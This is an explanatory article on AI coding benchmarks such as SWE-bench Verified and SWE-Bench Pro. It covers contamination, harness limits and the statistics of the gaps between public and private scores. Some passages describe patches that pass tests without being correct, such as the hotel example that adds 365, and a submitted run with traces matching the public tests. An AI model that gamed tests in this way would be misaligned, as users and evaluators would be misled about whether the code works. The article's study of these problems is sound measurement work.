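# What AI coding scores on private codebases show about public benchmarks

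## How coding benchmarks work and what counts as unseen code

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to compare models. The best-known benchmarks take their tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Companies that try the same models on their own private code usually see lower scores. The models may have partly memorized the public tasks, but faulty tests, different software around the model, harder tasks or chance could also cause a drop. The cause matters to companies choosing a coding tool and to forecasters who use benchmark scores to estimate when AI will automate AI research.

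### From a bug report to a score

Most of these benchmarks are built the same way. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from ordinary activity on GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code. A project's files and their history of changes make up its repository. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". A developer with a fix submits a "pull request", a proposed change that maintainers can merge into the code.

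SWE-bench draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. Its developers kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests (short programs that run part of the code and check the result). That left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix and removed any candidate where no test went from failing to passing, or where the software would not install. Of the remaining 2,294 tasks, 850 come from the web framework Django.

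Suppose an open-source library for hotel bookings has a function that counts the nights between two dates. A user opens an issue reporting that the function returns −362 instead of 3 for a stay from December 30, 2021 to January 2, 2022. The code subtracts day-of-the-year numbers, in this case 2 minus 364. A developer changes it to subtract full dates and adds a test for a stay over New Year, and the maintainers merge the change.

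To turn this into a benchmark task, someone rewinds the repository to just before the fix. The text of the issue becomes the model's instructions. The developer's code change, known as the reference patch or gold patch, and the new test are hidden from the model. The New Year test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it is a "fail-to-pass" test. The library also has older tests, such as one for a week in June and one that expects an error when the departure comes before the arrival. These already passed before the fix and must keep passing, so they are "pass-to-pass" tests.

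The model works inside a harness, the software that provides tools and files and limits the model's steps and spending. The model reads the issue, looks through the old code and submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. A script then restores the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

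Three models might attempt the hotel task in different ways. The first subtracts full dates, as the developer did, and resolves it. The second fixes the New Year stay but deletes the check for reversed dates, so an old test fails and the model gets no credit. The third keeps the faulty subtraction and adds 365 whenever the result is negative. This patch passes every test and earns the same credit as the correct one, though it will count one night too few for stays that span New Year at the end of a leap year. A model's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves with one attempt at each.

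Real tasks are bigger than this one mainly because more code surrounds the fault. Jimenez and colleagues found that the median task has a 140-word description and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The reference patch usually changes about 15 lines in a single function. One fail-to-pass test checks the repair, and 51 others check that existing behavior still works. Much of the job is therefore finding the code to change. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple text search selected its input files, and 4.8% when the researchers supplied the files that the human developer had edited.

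### Why the score came to stand for engineering ability

Earlier coding benchmarks mostly posed self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. SWE-bench used real requests, large codebases and automatic grading, and in 2023 models could solve almost none of its tasks. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities that counted the ability to complete software tasks unaided toward a risk level for autonomy.

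OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tasks were ones no model could fairly be expected to solve. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024. GPT-4o's best resolve rate was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. The developers checked whether the tasks were clear and the tests fair, but not whether the answers were already in models' training data. The announcement warned that models trained on internet text had probably been trained on some of this material.

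Human screening still gave SWE-bench Verified scores authority. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts how the scores became standard in launches of leading models, with the top score reaching 80.9% by early 2026, and explains why the company had stopped reporting them.

SWE-bench Verified tests a narrower range of work than a software engineer's job, so a score of 80.9% does not mean that a model can do four-fifths of that job. Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark's 500 tasks for the research group Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and five repositories supply over 80%. Bug fixes make up 87%. The screeners had estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another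 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks.

### What a score can support

In educational and psychological testing, the consensus definition of validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use (Shepard, 2016). The same score can therefore support one conclusion well and another badly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what their makers claimed.

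If a model resolves 80% of SWE-bench Verified, the most modest conclusion is that it can do those tasks with that harness. This conclusion depends on little besides sound tests, and it holds even if the model reproduces fixes from its training data, because those fixes still repair the bugs.

A more ambitious conclusion is that the model can do similar tasks it has not seen. Brand and Denain meant this when they wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories on their own. Memorized solutions would seriously weaken that evidence, and they rated the risk of contamination as high.

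Buyers and forecasters usually want to conclude that the model can do a company's work. That conclusion holds only if the company's work resembles the benchmark, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists what public task sets tend to leave out: private dependencies, thin tests, half-stated requirements, house conventions, and changes that span several repositories. Patches that pass the tests may also fall short of what a team would accept. The evaluation organization METR estimated in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, though those agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

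Suppose the same model resolves only 50% of a company's tasks. If it did better on the benchmark because it had memorized solutions, its benchmark score is weak evidence of how well it would do on similar unseen tasks. If the scores differ only because the company's tasks are longer and vaguer, the benchmark score may still predict performance on similar unseen tasks, but it is a poor guide to performance on the company's work.

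### Four things that can be unseen

"Private" and "unseen" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A model's training data can lack the solution, the task, the repository, or a firm's conventions and internal tools, and in practice it may lack some of these but include others. The table gives four typical cases for a model whose training ended last month.

| Code | Solution | Task | Repository | Conventions and tools |
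|---|---|---|---|---|
| A SWE-bench Verified task | public for years | public for years | familiar | familiar |
| A Django issue from last week | new | new | familiar | familiar |
| A bug in a startup's private web shop, built with Django | new | new | new | mostly familiar |
| A change to a large firm's in-house build system | new | new | new | new |

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tried to separate memory of particular tasks from familiarity with particular repositories. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, without any code, and asked which file needed the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the models named a correct file 60 to 76% of the time. On later issues from Django and two other SWE-bench repositories, they did so 50 to 68% of the time. On issues from pandas and PyTorch, two very popular projects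 outside the benchmark, every model stayed below 53%. The smaller drop, on the later issues, looks like an effect of memory of particular tasks, and the larger drop, on pandas and PyTorch, looks like an effect of familiarity with particular repositories. Both readings are uncertain, because the later issues were newer than SWE-bench but not always newer than the models, and the right file may just be harder to guess in PyTorch.

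The pandas and PyTorch figures also show that some public code is more familiar to models than other public code. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran a similar test with two Claude models in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*. Claude 3.5 named every file that needed editing for 65% of SWE-bench Verified issues, but for only 12.2% of issues from five other well-known Python projects, among them Ansible and LangChain. When naming one correct file was enough, the figures were 72.8% and 43%. The gap narrowed from about fivefold to less than twofold, which suggests that fixes in the other projects touch more files and that part of the gap arises because those issues are harder.

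Researchers can also keep the task and make the repository look unfamiliar. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the SWE-bench Verified repositories by renaming files, functions and classes, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reworded the issues, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The resolve rates of four mostly lightweight models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Rewording the issue alone lowered the rates by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested that way. In one Django task, the model still produced the same patch but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

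Misleading names might make a task harder even for a model that had never seen the original code. Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, which resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. This is some evidence that the names alone don't lower scores, but not much, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks, and a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks.

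Private code can still resemble code a model was trained on. The startup's web shop in the table has never been public, but its folder layout and its usual ways of handling a form or a database query will match patterns the model has learned from other Django code. Jarmak also points out that a private task set loses its protection once its owner shares it widely with vendors or uses it repeatedly while developing an agent.

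### Five causes of a gap

At least five things can separate a model's public score from its private one.

A task is exposed if the task, its solution or its repository reached the model or its developers before the test. Contamination, which is exposure through training data, gets the most attention. Developers can also adapt their harness to a public benchmark without training the model on it, by keeping only the changes that raise the score.

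Grading errors can also affect scores. Tests can pass a wrong solution (a false acceptance), as with the patch that added 365, or fail a correct one (a false rejection), for instance by requiring an error message that isn't in the issue. If the private tests are stricter or sloppier than the public ones, equally good sets of patches will get different scores.

The harness and its limits can matter as much as the model. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task selection, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that scores rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits and reran key models. A company that tests a model with a basic harness and compares the result with a developer's published score is partly measuring the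 difference between the harnesses.

The code and the requests themselves may also differ in language, size, age or clarity. Scores vary between projects even within one public benchmark. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 6.15% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench and 1.94% of those from the algebra library SymPy.

Finally, scores vary by chance. A resolve rate *p* measured on *n* tasks has a standard error of about √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a model that resolves half of such tasks in the long run, the standard error is 2.2 points on a set of 500 and 5 points on a private set of 100, so its scores on the two sets can differ by 10 points by chance alone. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

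A raw gap is the sum of all this:

public score − private score = exposure + grading + harness and limits + code and requests + chance

Any term in the gap between public and private scores can be negative. If a company's tests are lax enough to add 5 points to its private score, the other causes of a 20-point raw gap add up to 25 points, so the effect of exposure can be larger than the raw gap. The terms also affect one another. OpenAI found signs that models that had seen a task before did better partly because they knew details that the tests required but the task description omitted. Exposure raises scores more when the tests are bad, and fixing the tests would shrink both the exposure term and the test-quality term.

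## The gap between the public and commercial sets of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Some of its tasks come from open-source projects and some from private code that Scale bought from startups. Scale built both kinds the same way and ran the same models on them, so a difference between the two scores should have little to do with the harness or the grading method. The remaining explanations would be that the models saw the public code in training, that the code itself differs, or chance. The published scores don't quite allow this comparison, because Scale later changed its harness and its limits on how much work a model can do, and seems not to have rerun the older models on the private code.

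### Three sets built the same way

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, split into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository | Code | What Scale releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | 66 | open source, copyleft licence | tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | 72 | open source, copyleft licence | nothing |
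| Commercial | 276 | 18 | 15 | startups' private code | scores |

To find tasks, Scale searched each project's history for consecutive saved versions where the second fixed a bug or added a feature. As in SWE-bench, the developers' own tests became the grading tests, and their code became the reference patch. Scale left out trivial changes of up to ten lines. The average reference patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and Deng and colleagues expect some tasks to take a professional hours or days. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

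Developers often save a version with a terse note or none, so Scale had people write a full description of each task. One task comes from Open Library, which aims to give every published book a web page. The site fills gaps in its book records from Amazon and ISBNdb, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. The description explains why the change is useful and lists requirements. For example, the new function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and if Google returns more than one match for a book, the code must log a warning and skip the book. Where the tests call new functions or classes, the description also gives their names and locations.

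When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the list of names, GPT-5's resolve rate on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions and so reject some correct ones. The commercial tasks combine private code with unusually complete instructions, so a company whose developers write two-line requests could see lower scores than the commercial set suggests.

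The commercial tasks may also differ from the public ones in ways that nobody outside Scale can check. Deng and colleagues analyzed results by language, patch size and repository only for the public set, to avoid leaking the startups' code. On that set, models generally did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript. A Hacker News commenter counted 280 Go, 266 Python, 165 JavaScript and 20 TypeScript tasks in it. If the startups wrote mostly JavaScript and TypeScript, as many young web companies do, models would probably score lower on their code even if they had never seen the public code.

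### Do copyleft licences keep code out of training data?

For the public and held-out sets, Scale chose open-source projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to offer the source under the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that these terms create a legal barrier that makes proprietary models unlikely to have been trained on the code.

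The argument depends on whether AI developers avoid training on code under such licences, and there is little public evidence either way. In September 2025, several Hacker News commenters doubted that developers respect the licences. One pointed out that licences would not matter if courts treated training as fair use, and another saw no reason for Chinese companies to comply. A commenter who claimed to have worked on the problem at Google replied that the company avoids restrictively licensed code as well as it can. Someone who identified themselves as one of the benchmark's developers called the licence "a best attempt at decontamination" and said that only the commercial set offered real decontamination. These are anonymous forum comments, and the most favorable one describes only one company's efforts.

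Even if a developer filters its training data by licence, the data could still include copies of the same code from other repositories, or discussions of a fix from elsewhere. The licence probably makes exposure less likely than for SWE-bench Verified, whose projects mostly have permissive licences, but it is weak evidence that models have not seen the public set.

It also doesn't stop people from adapting to the tasks after their release. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, describes a case from September 2026 in which someone submitted a result of 570 out of 731 public tasks, then asked Scale not to publish it. The submitter explained that the run had used open material, that seven patches were made after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 results contained traces matching public tests or later public versions of the code.

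The commercial set is much better protected because its code was never public, but the protection isn't perfect. To test a proprietary model, Scale normally has to send the tasks to a service that the model's developer runs. Scale Labs, which publishes the company's leaderboards, has a rule that a model can appear only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Yet Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard lists five OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Developers may well keep the tasks they receive out of their training data, but the set's privacy now depends partly on their doing so.

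### The gap at launch

In its launch announcement, Scale AI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Scale AI's leaderboard listed GPT-5's public score as 23.26%, so the 23.1% is probably an error. Deng and colleagues also give scores on both sets for four other runs, including one of GPT-5 with a higher "reasoning effort", a setting that lets the model think for longer.

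A gap means little unless it is larger than its margin of error. Scale's margins are 95% intervals, or about 1.96 times the standard error. The margin on the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Opus 4.1 has a margin of 3.0 points on the public set and 4.5 on the commercial set, so the margin on its gap is √(3.0² + 4.5²), or 5.4 points. Its gap is 4.9 points, so chance alone could explain it.

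| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap (points) | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

All six runs scored lower on the commercial set than on the public set, and three of the gaps exceed their margins of error. Two of those three gaps are from runs of the same model.

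All five models came out before September 2025, so they can't have trained on the tasks in the form that Scale released. But they may have trained on the public repositories, including the developers' own fixes. The gap at launch could therefore reflect familiarity with open-source code, memory of particular fixes, harder commercial tasks or luck. For models that came out later, it could also reflect training on the published benchmark.

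### Old commercial scores and new public ones

In October 2025, Scale AI explained that it had limited each attempt behind the launch scores to $2 and 50 turns. A turn is one round in which the model acts and sees the result. These limits held the models back, so Scale AI was running them again with up to 250 turns and no cost limit.

The new limits raised GPT-5's score at high effort on the public set from 25.9% to 41.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 17.6% to 42.7%. But when Morph copied the commercial leaderboard in September 2026, it still showed 14.9% for GPT-5 and 9.1% for Sonnet 4, the same as at launch. Longer runs would very likely have changed these scores, so they almost certainly predate the new limits.

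The gap between the public and commercial leaderboards has grown from 8 points to 27 for GPT-5 and from 8.5 to 34 for Sonnet 4. All of that growth comes from the extra turns on the public side. GPT-5's two scores also seem to use different effort settings. The current version of the paper by Deng and colleagues has the same mismatch. Its main results list the higher public scores next to the old commercial ones and describe a significant gap between the sets, although its settings paragraph gives a 50-turn limit for all models.

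Nobody has published GPT-5's commercial score with the longer limits, but we can estimate a rough range. If the extra turns added as many points on the commercial set as on the public set, GPT-5 at high effort would rise from 15.7% to about 32%, and the gap would stay at 10 points. If they raised both scores in the same proportion, the commercial score would reach about 25%, and the gap would be about 16 points, still far below 27.

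A tight limit may also distort the launch comparison. In the 50-turn runs on the public set, 73% of GPT-5's failed attempts ended without a submitted patch, against 26% of Opus 4.1's. Deng and colleagues used another model to classify these failures, and it attributed most of GPT-5's to poor tool use, so running out of turns may not be the main cause. Still, the limits clearly lowered some models' scores more than others'. If the commercial tasks take longer to explore, the limits would also have lowered every model's score more on that set.

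OpenAI reports that the best models' scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but nearly a third of that apparent progress is due to settings. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score in a short run at medium effort. The same model reached 41.8% with high effort and longer runs.

Scale discloses some of these differences in footnotes. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard for the public set shows capped runs in gray and lists a limit of 250 turns and unlimited cost for all other rows. An asterisk marks five newer rows that used mini-swe-agent, a simpler harness than the SWE-Agent software used for the earlier scores. Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard has asterisks on only four rows and gives no turn limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro has an asterisk on the public leaderboard but apparently not on the commercial one, so its 13.9-point gap may compare scores from two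 different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 (45.9% public, 23.4% commercial) and Gemini 3 Pro (43.3% public, 18.0% commercial) have even larger gaps, and it is unclear whether their commercial runs had the longer limits.

That leaves four models tested with the same harness on both sets, two of them from Meta's Muse Spark series. Their turn limits probably match too, since Scale ran them long after dropping the 50-turn cap, but the footnotes don't confirm this.

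| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap (points) | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

Three of the four gaps exceed their margins, and Opus 4.6's does not. Whether the gap has grown since launch depends on whether one measures it in points or relative to the public score. The average gap rose from 6 points to 10, as one might expect if newer models had more exposure to the public tasks. But the launch models' scores were on average a third lower on the commercial set than on the public set, and these four models' scores were less than a fifth lower. Gaps in points tend to grow as scores rise from a low level, because a model that resolves 5% of the public tasks can't lose 10 points.

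Neither leaderboard covers the newest models, and according to Morph, neither has changed since July 2026. In September Scale released a revised public set of 642 tasks, and Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at about 99% on it. For a model with that score, the gap is roughly the share of commercial tasks it fails. Some of those failures could come from faulty tests, since the revision covers only the public set.

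### Developers' scores and Scale's

AI developers also publish their own SWE-Bench Pro scores, usually for the public set and with their own harness. The table compares developers' scores with those Scale measured on the public set. AI Stats collected the developers' scores, except for GPT-5.4, where Morph did.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Scale's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
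| GPT-5.2 | 55.6 | 29.9 | +25.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.4 | 41.0 | +15.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2 | 46.1 | +8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.0 | 45.9 | +6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 | −1.4 |
| Muse Spark | 52.4 | 55.0 | −2.6 |

Morph estimates the developers' advantage at 10 to 30 points and attributes most of it to better tools and search. For these six models, the advantage ranges from slightly below zero to 26 points, and Scale ran the two models with no advantage on its newer harness. A large advantage may therefore be due as much to Scale's older setup as to any special tuning by the developer.

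In Scale's own runs, GPT-5.2 scores 29.9% on the public set and 23.8% on the commercial set, a gap of about 6 points. OpenAI reports 55.6% for the model on the public set. Comparing OpenAI's score with Scale's commercial score gives a gap of about 32 points, but 26 of those points are the difference between OpenAI's and Scale's results on the same public tasks, not a loss on private code.

Developers' scores aren't always comparable either. The Opus 4.5 figure is an average over five attempts, while the Gemini figure is from one. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* compares the company's new coding model with Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had not published a score. Cognition ran Opus 4.6 in three harnesses and reported the best result, which favors the rival model and tends to give a higher score than a single run would. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating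 AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in the same plain, command-line-only harness. That is fairer for ranking models, though it may understate what a model can do with better tools.

The choice between two well-developed harnesses can matter much less than it appears to from these tables. Morph reports that a team at imec, a Belgian research institute, ran two open models on 64 of the public tasks with three popular harnesses. One model resolved 33, 31 and 28 tasks, and the other 33, 32 and 32. With so few tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Limits on turns and spending probably explain more of the larger differences, and Scale keeps raising its limits. In July 2026 it doubled the step limit to 500 for newer models on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a related group of benchmarks.

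### Why the margins of error are too small

According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* results page, the margins come from the standard formula for proportions. The formula treats every task as a separate draw, but the 276 commercial tasks come from only 18 repositories. Tasks from the same repository share a language, a build system and a style of testing, so if one is hard for a model, the others probably are too. Deng and colleagues found that on some public repositories every model scored below 10%, while on others some models scored above 50%. The commercial scores could have been quite different if Scale had bought code from 18 other startups.

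Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the average number of tasks per repository and *ρ* measures how alike a repository's tasks are. *ρ* is 0 if the repository makes no difference and 1 if a model always resolves either all of a repository's tasks or none of them.

Scale hasn't published a value for *ρ*, but we can estimate it roughly from the spread between repositories. If a model resolves 25% of tasks on average, and its rate varies between repositories with a standard deviation of 12 points, then *ρ* is 0.12² / (0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.08. With 15 tasks per repository, the commercial margin grows by a factor of about 1.5. The public margin grows by a factor of 2.5 because the public tasks come from only 11 repositories, with 66 tasks each. By this estimate, the public set is no more precise than the commercial set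 as a measure of performance on code in general, even though it has more tasks.

With these factors, the margin on the gap for GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 rises from 7 points to between 12 and 13. GPT-5.4's gap of 15.7 points is still larger than that, but the two Muse Spark models' gaps of about 10 points are not. The launch gaps for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 are close to or below their margins. The value of *ρ* is a guess, and the correction is imprecise with so few repositories, but even a modest similarity between tasks makes most of the gaps uncertain.

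This correction matters for conclusions about private code in general. It matters much less for whether models do worse on Scale's 276 commercial tasks than on its 731 public ones. They almost certainly do, since all ten comparisons in the two tables of gaps show lower scores on the commercial tasks. But the comparisons can't show whether models would also do worse on private code elsewhere, because every model faced the same two sets of tasks. If Scale happened to buy unusually difficult code, that alone would produce all ten gaps.

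Differences between models are more informative, since a difficult set is difficult for all of them. GPT-5.4 is 7.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the public set but 3.7 points behind on the commercial set. Its score therefore drops 10.9 points more than Opus 4.6's, with a margin of error of about 10 points if the four scores are independent. A general difference in difficulty explains this poorly. GPT-5.4 might have had more exposure to the public tasks, or it might be weaker in the startups' languages, or Opus 4.6 might have benefited more from flaws in the test environment. The difference might also be due to chance, because it is the largest of the six pairwise differences among four models. Morph recommends choosing a model for private code by its commercial score, but a lead of 3.7 points is too small to support a choice between these two.

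### What the held-out set could settle

The 858 held-out tasks could help to explain the gap. They resemble the public tasks in that they come from open-source projects with copyleft licences, and they resemble the commercial tasks in that Scale has never released them. A score on the held-out set would divide the gap into two parts:

public − commercial = (public − held-out) + (held-out − commercial)

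The difference between a model's scores on the public and held-out sets would mainly reflect exposure to the released tasks, through training or repeated adjustment of a harness. Deng and colleagues set the held-out tasks aside to test for this. The difference between its held-out and commercial scores would mainly reflect the kind of repository, since neither set has been public. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 59.1% on the public set and 43.4% on the commercial set. Exposure to the released tasks could explain only about 2 points of that 16-point gap if the model scored 57% on the held-out set, but about 13 if it scored 46%.

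Each part would mix more than one effect. The public and held-out tasks in the first part come from different projects, and one group may be harder. With the value of *ρ* used above, the margin on a single comparison between the two groups would again be about 12 points. The second part would include any benefit from knowing open-source code, because the held-out tasks are unreleased but their repositories and original fixes are on the internet, where a model could have learned them. It would also include differences in language, size and quality between open-source projects and startups' code.

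Scale could largely remove that second weakness by testing old models as well as new ones. GPT-5 came out before the public tasks did, so a difference between its public and held-out scores can't come from training on the released tasks. If GPT-5 scored 2 points lower on the held-out set, and a model from 2026 scored 9 points lower with the same harness and limits, the first 2 points would be a fair estimate of how much harder the held-out tasks are. The other 7 would be a sign of exposure to the public tasks since their release. This would work best for models with mid-range scores. A model that resolves 99% of the public tasks can hardly score any higher on them, so any further advantage from exposure would barely show, and faulty tests in the held-out set would look like a loss of ability.

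Scale doesn't appear to have published any scores on the held-out set. Scale Labs says it reserves the set for future analysis and internal evaluations, and that the results won't appear on its public leaderboards.

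## Evidence that models have met public benchmark tasks before

Since Scale has published no scores on the held-out set, the most direct evidence of exposure comes from prompting the models. A model that can reproduce a fix when given only the task's ID must have been exposed to that task before. Researchers have run several such tests, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, and the results leave little doubt that this has happened with some of the tasks. It is harder to say how much this raises the models' scores.

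### What models can recite

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own results, where GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. A developer who hadn't seen the fix could add the same feature under another name and fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

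OpenAI then searched for exposure more systematically and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details that the model it was questioning hadn't received. It could reword its questions, change the model's general instructions, write the first words of the model's answer and build on earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model rated the reply from "none" to "strong" for signs of contamination. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI staff also reviewed the published examples by hand.

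OpenAI published one example per model, and Gemini's is the most convincing. Gemini 3 Flash described the bug in a Django task from the task's ID alone. The bug let usernames end in a line break. The model then wrote out the whole reference patch, including the line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a fragment of the description, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It answered with the exact condition that Django's developers had added, including a check for a missing password, which the fragment didn't mention. GPT-5.2 had memorized the text of the fix, but its patch didn't work. It put the check before the code that looks for a login name under another label, so a login that supplies an email address instead of a username would fail.

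Claude Opus 4.5's example is weaker evidence. GPT-5 told it that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had stopped an automatic data conversion. Opus named the file and function, and quoted a comment and several lines of code. The fix had deleted those lines, so Opus could have learned them from Astropy's earlier public code without seeing the task or its solution.

These examples show that all three models had seen at least some of the benchmark's material. They don't show how common this is, because OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks had strong signs of contamination. Chen and colleagues tried to count such tasks before disguising their repositories. Human experts gave each model a task's ID, revealed the issue piece by piece, and checked each answer for details the model hadn't been given. Every model showed what the experts considered clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the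 tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more reliable, because the 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have worked out from the issue, and the experts didn't try the same procedure on tasks the models couldn't have seen.

The examples also don't show how many points exposure adds to a score. The 31 nearly impossible tasks give a rough idea, since they make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them thanks to exposure, they added 6.2 points to its score. But it may have solved some by luck or skill, and exposure may also have helped with easier tasks.

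OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of this evidence and because an audit had found many faulty tests. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect prior exposure to the tasks. It asked other developers to stop using the benchmark too, but researchers still use it. For example, *SWE-Touch* (2026), a study of coding agents whose users also edit the code, reports a score of 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

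### Weaker signs on SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended the public set of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning procedure had found some contamination there, but it was much rarer and milder, and no model produced a complete reference patch. OpenAI gave no numbers for this either. SWE-Bench Pro had also been public for only five months, so the result is weak evidence about models trained later in 2026.

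Solutions to public benchmark tasks are available for models to learn. In a forum post, the makers of *AgentSeal*, a tool that searches for copies of benchmark material, described an audit of all 731 public tasks. They found text from the reference patch in repositories other than the original for 234 tasks, or 32%. About three-quarters of the fixes were in the current main version of the original project's code.

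The audit measures whether copies of the tasks are available, but it doesn't test whether models remember them. The copies have no dates, and some may come from people who were running the benchmark. Only 12 tasks matched the tool's own index of public code. The post also says that 76 of the source repositories are probably in a large public training collection, but the public set comes from only 11 repositories, so that number can't be right.

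### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Unlike OpenAI's study, file-naming tests provide success rates and include groups of other tasks for comparison. Liang and colleagues asked ten models to name the faulty file without showing them any code. Some issues reveal the answer by mentioning a file path, so they also reported results without the issues that contain paths or import statements. The table gives the ten models' average success rates, calculated from the charts in the paper.

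| Source of the issues | All issues (%) | Without paths or imports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67 | 59 |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64 | 57 |
| Later issues from the same projects | 50 | 39 |
| Other popular projects | 50 | 37 |

The paper's text and charts give different ranges for the later issues. The range in the text is 50 to 68%, which suggests that models do worst when the project is unfamiliar. The range in the charts is 43 to 59%, and the models do no better on later issues from SWE-bench projects than on issues from other popular projects. If the charts are right, the models have an advantage on the old issues but not on the 12 projects in general. The advantage also extends beyond the 500 screened tasks, since the models did almost as well on the rest of SWE-bench.

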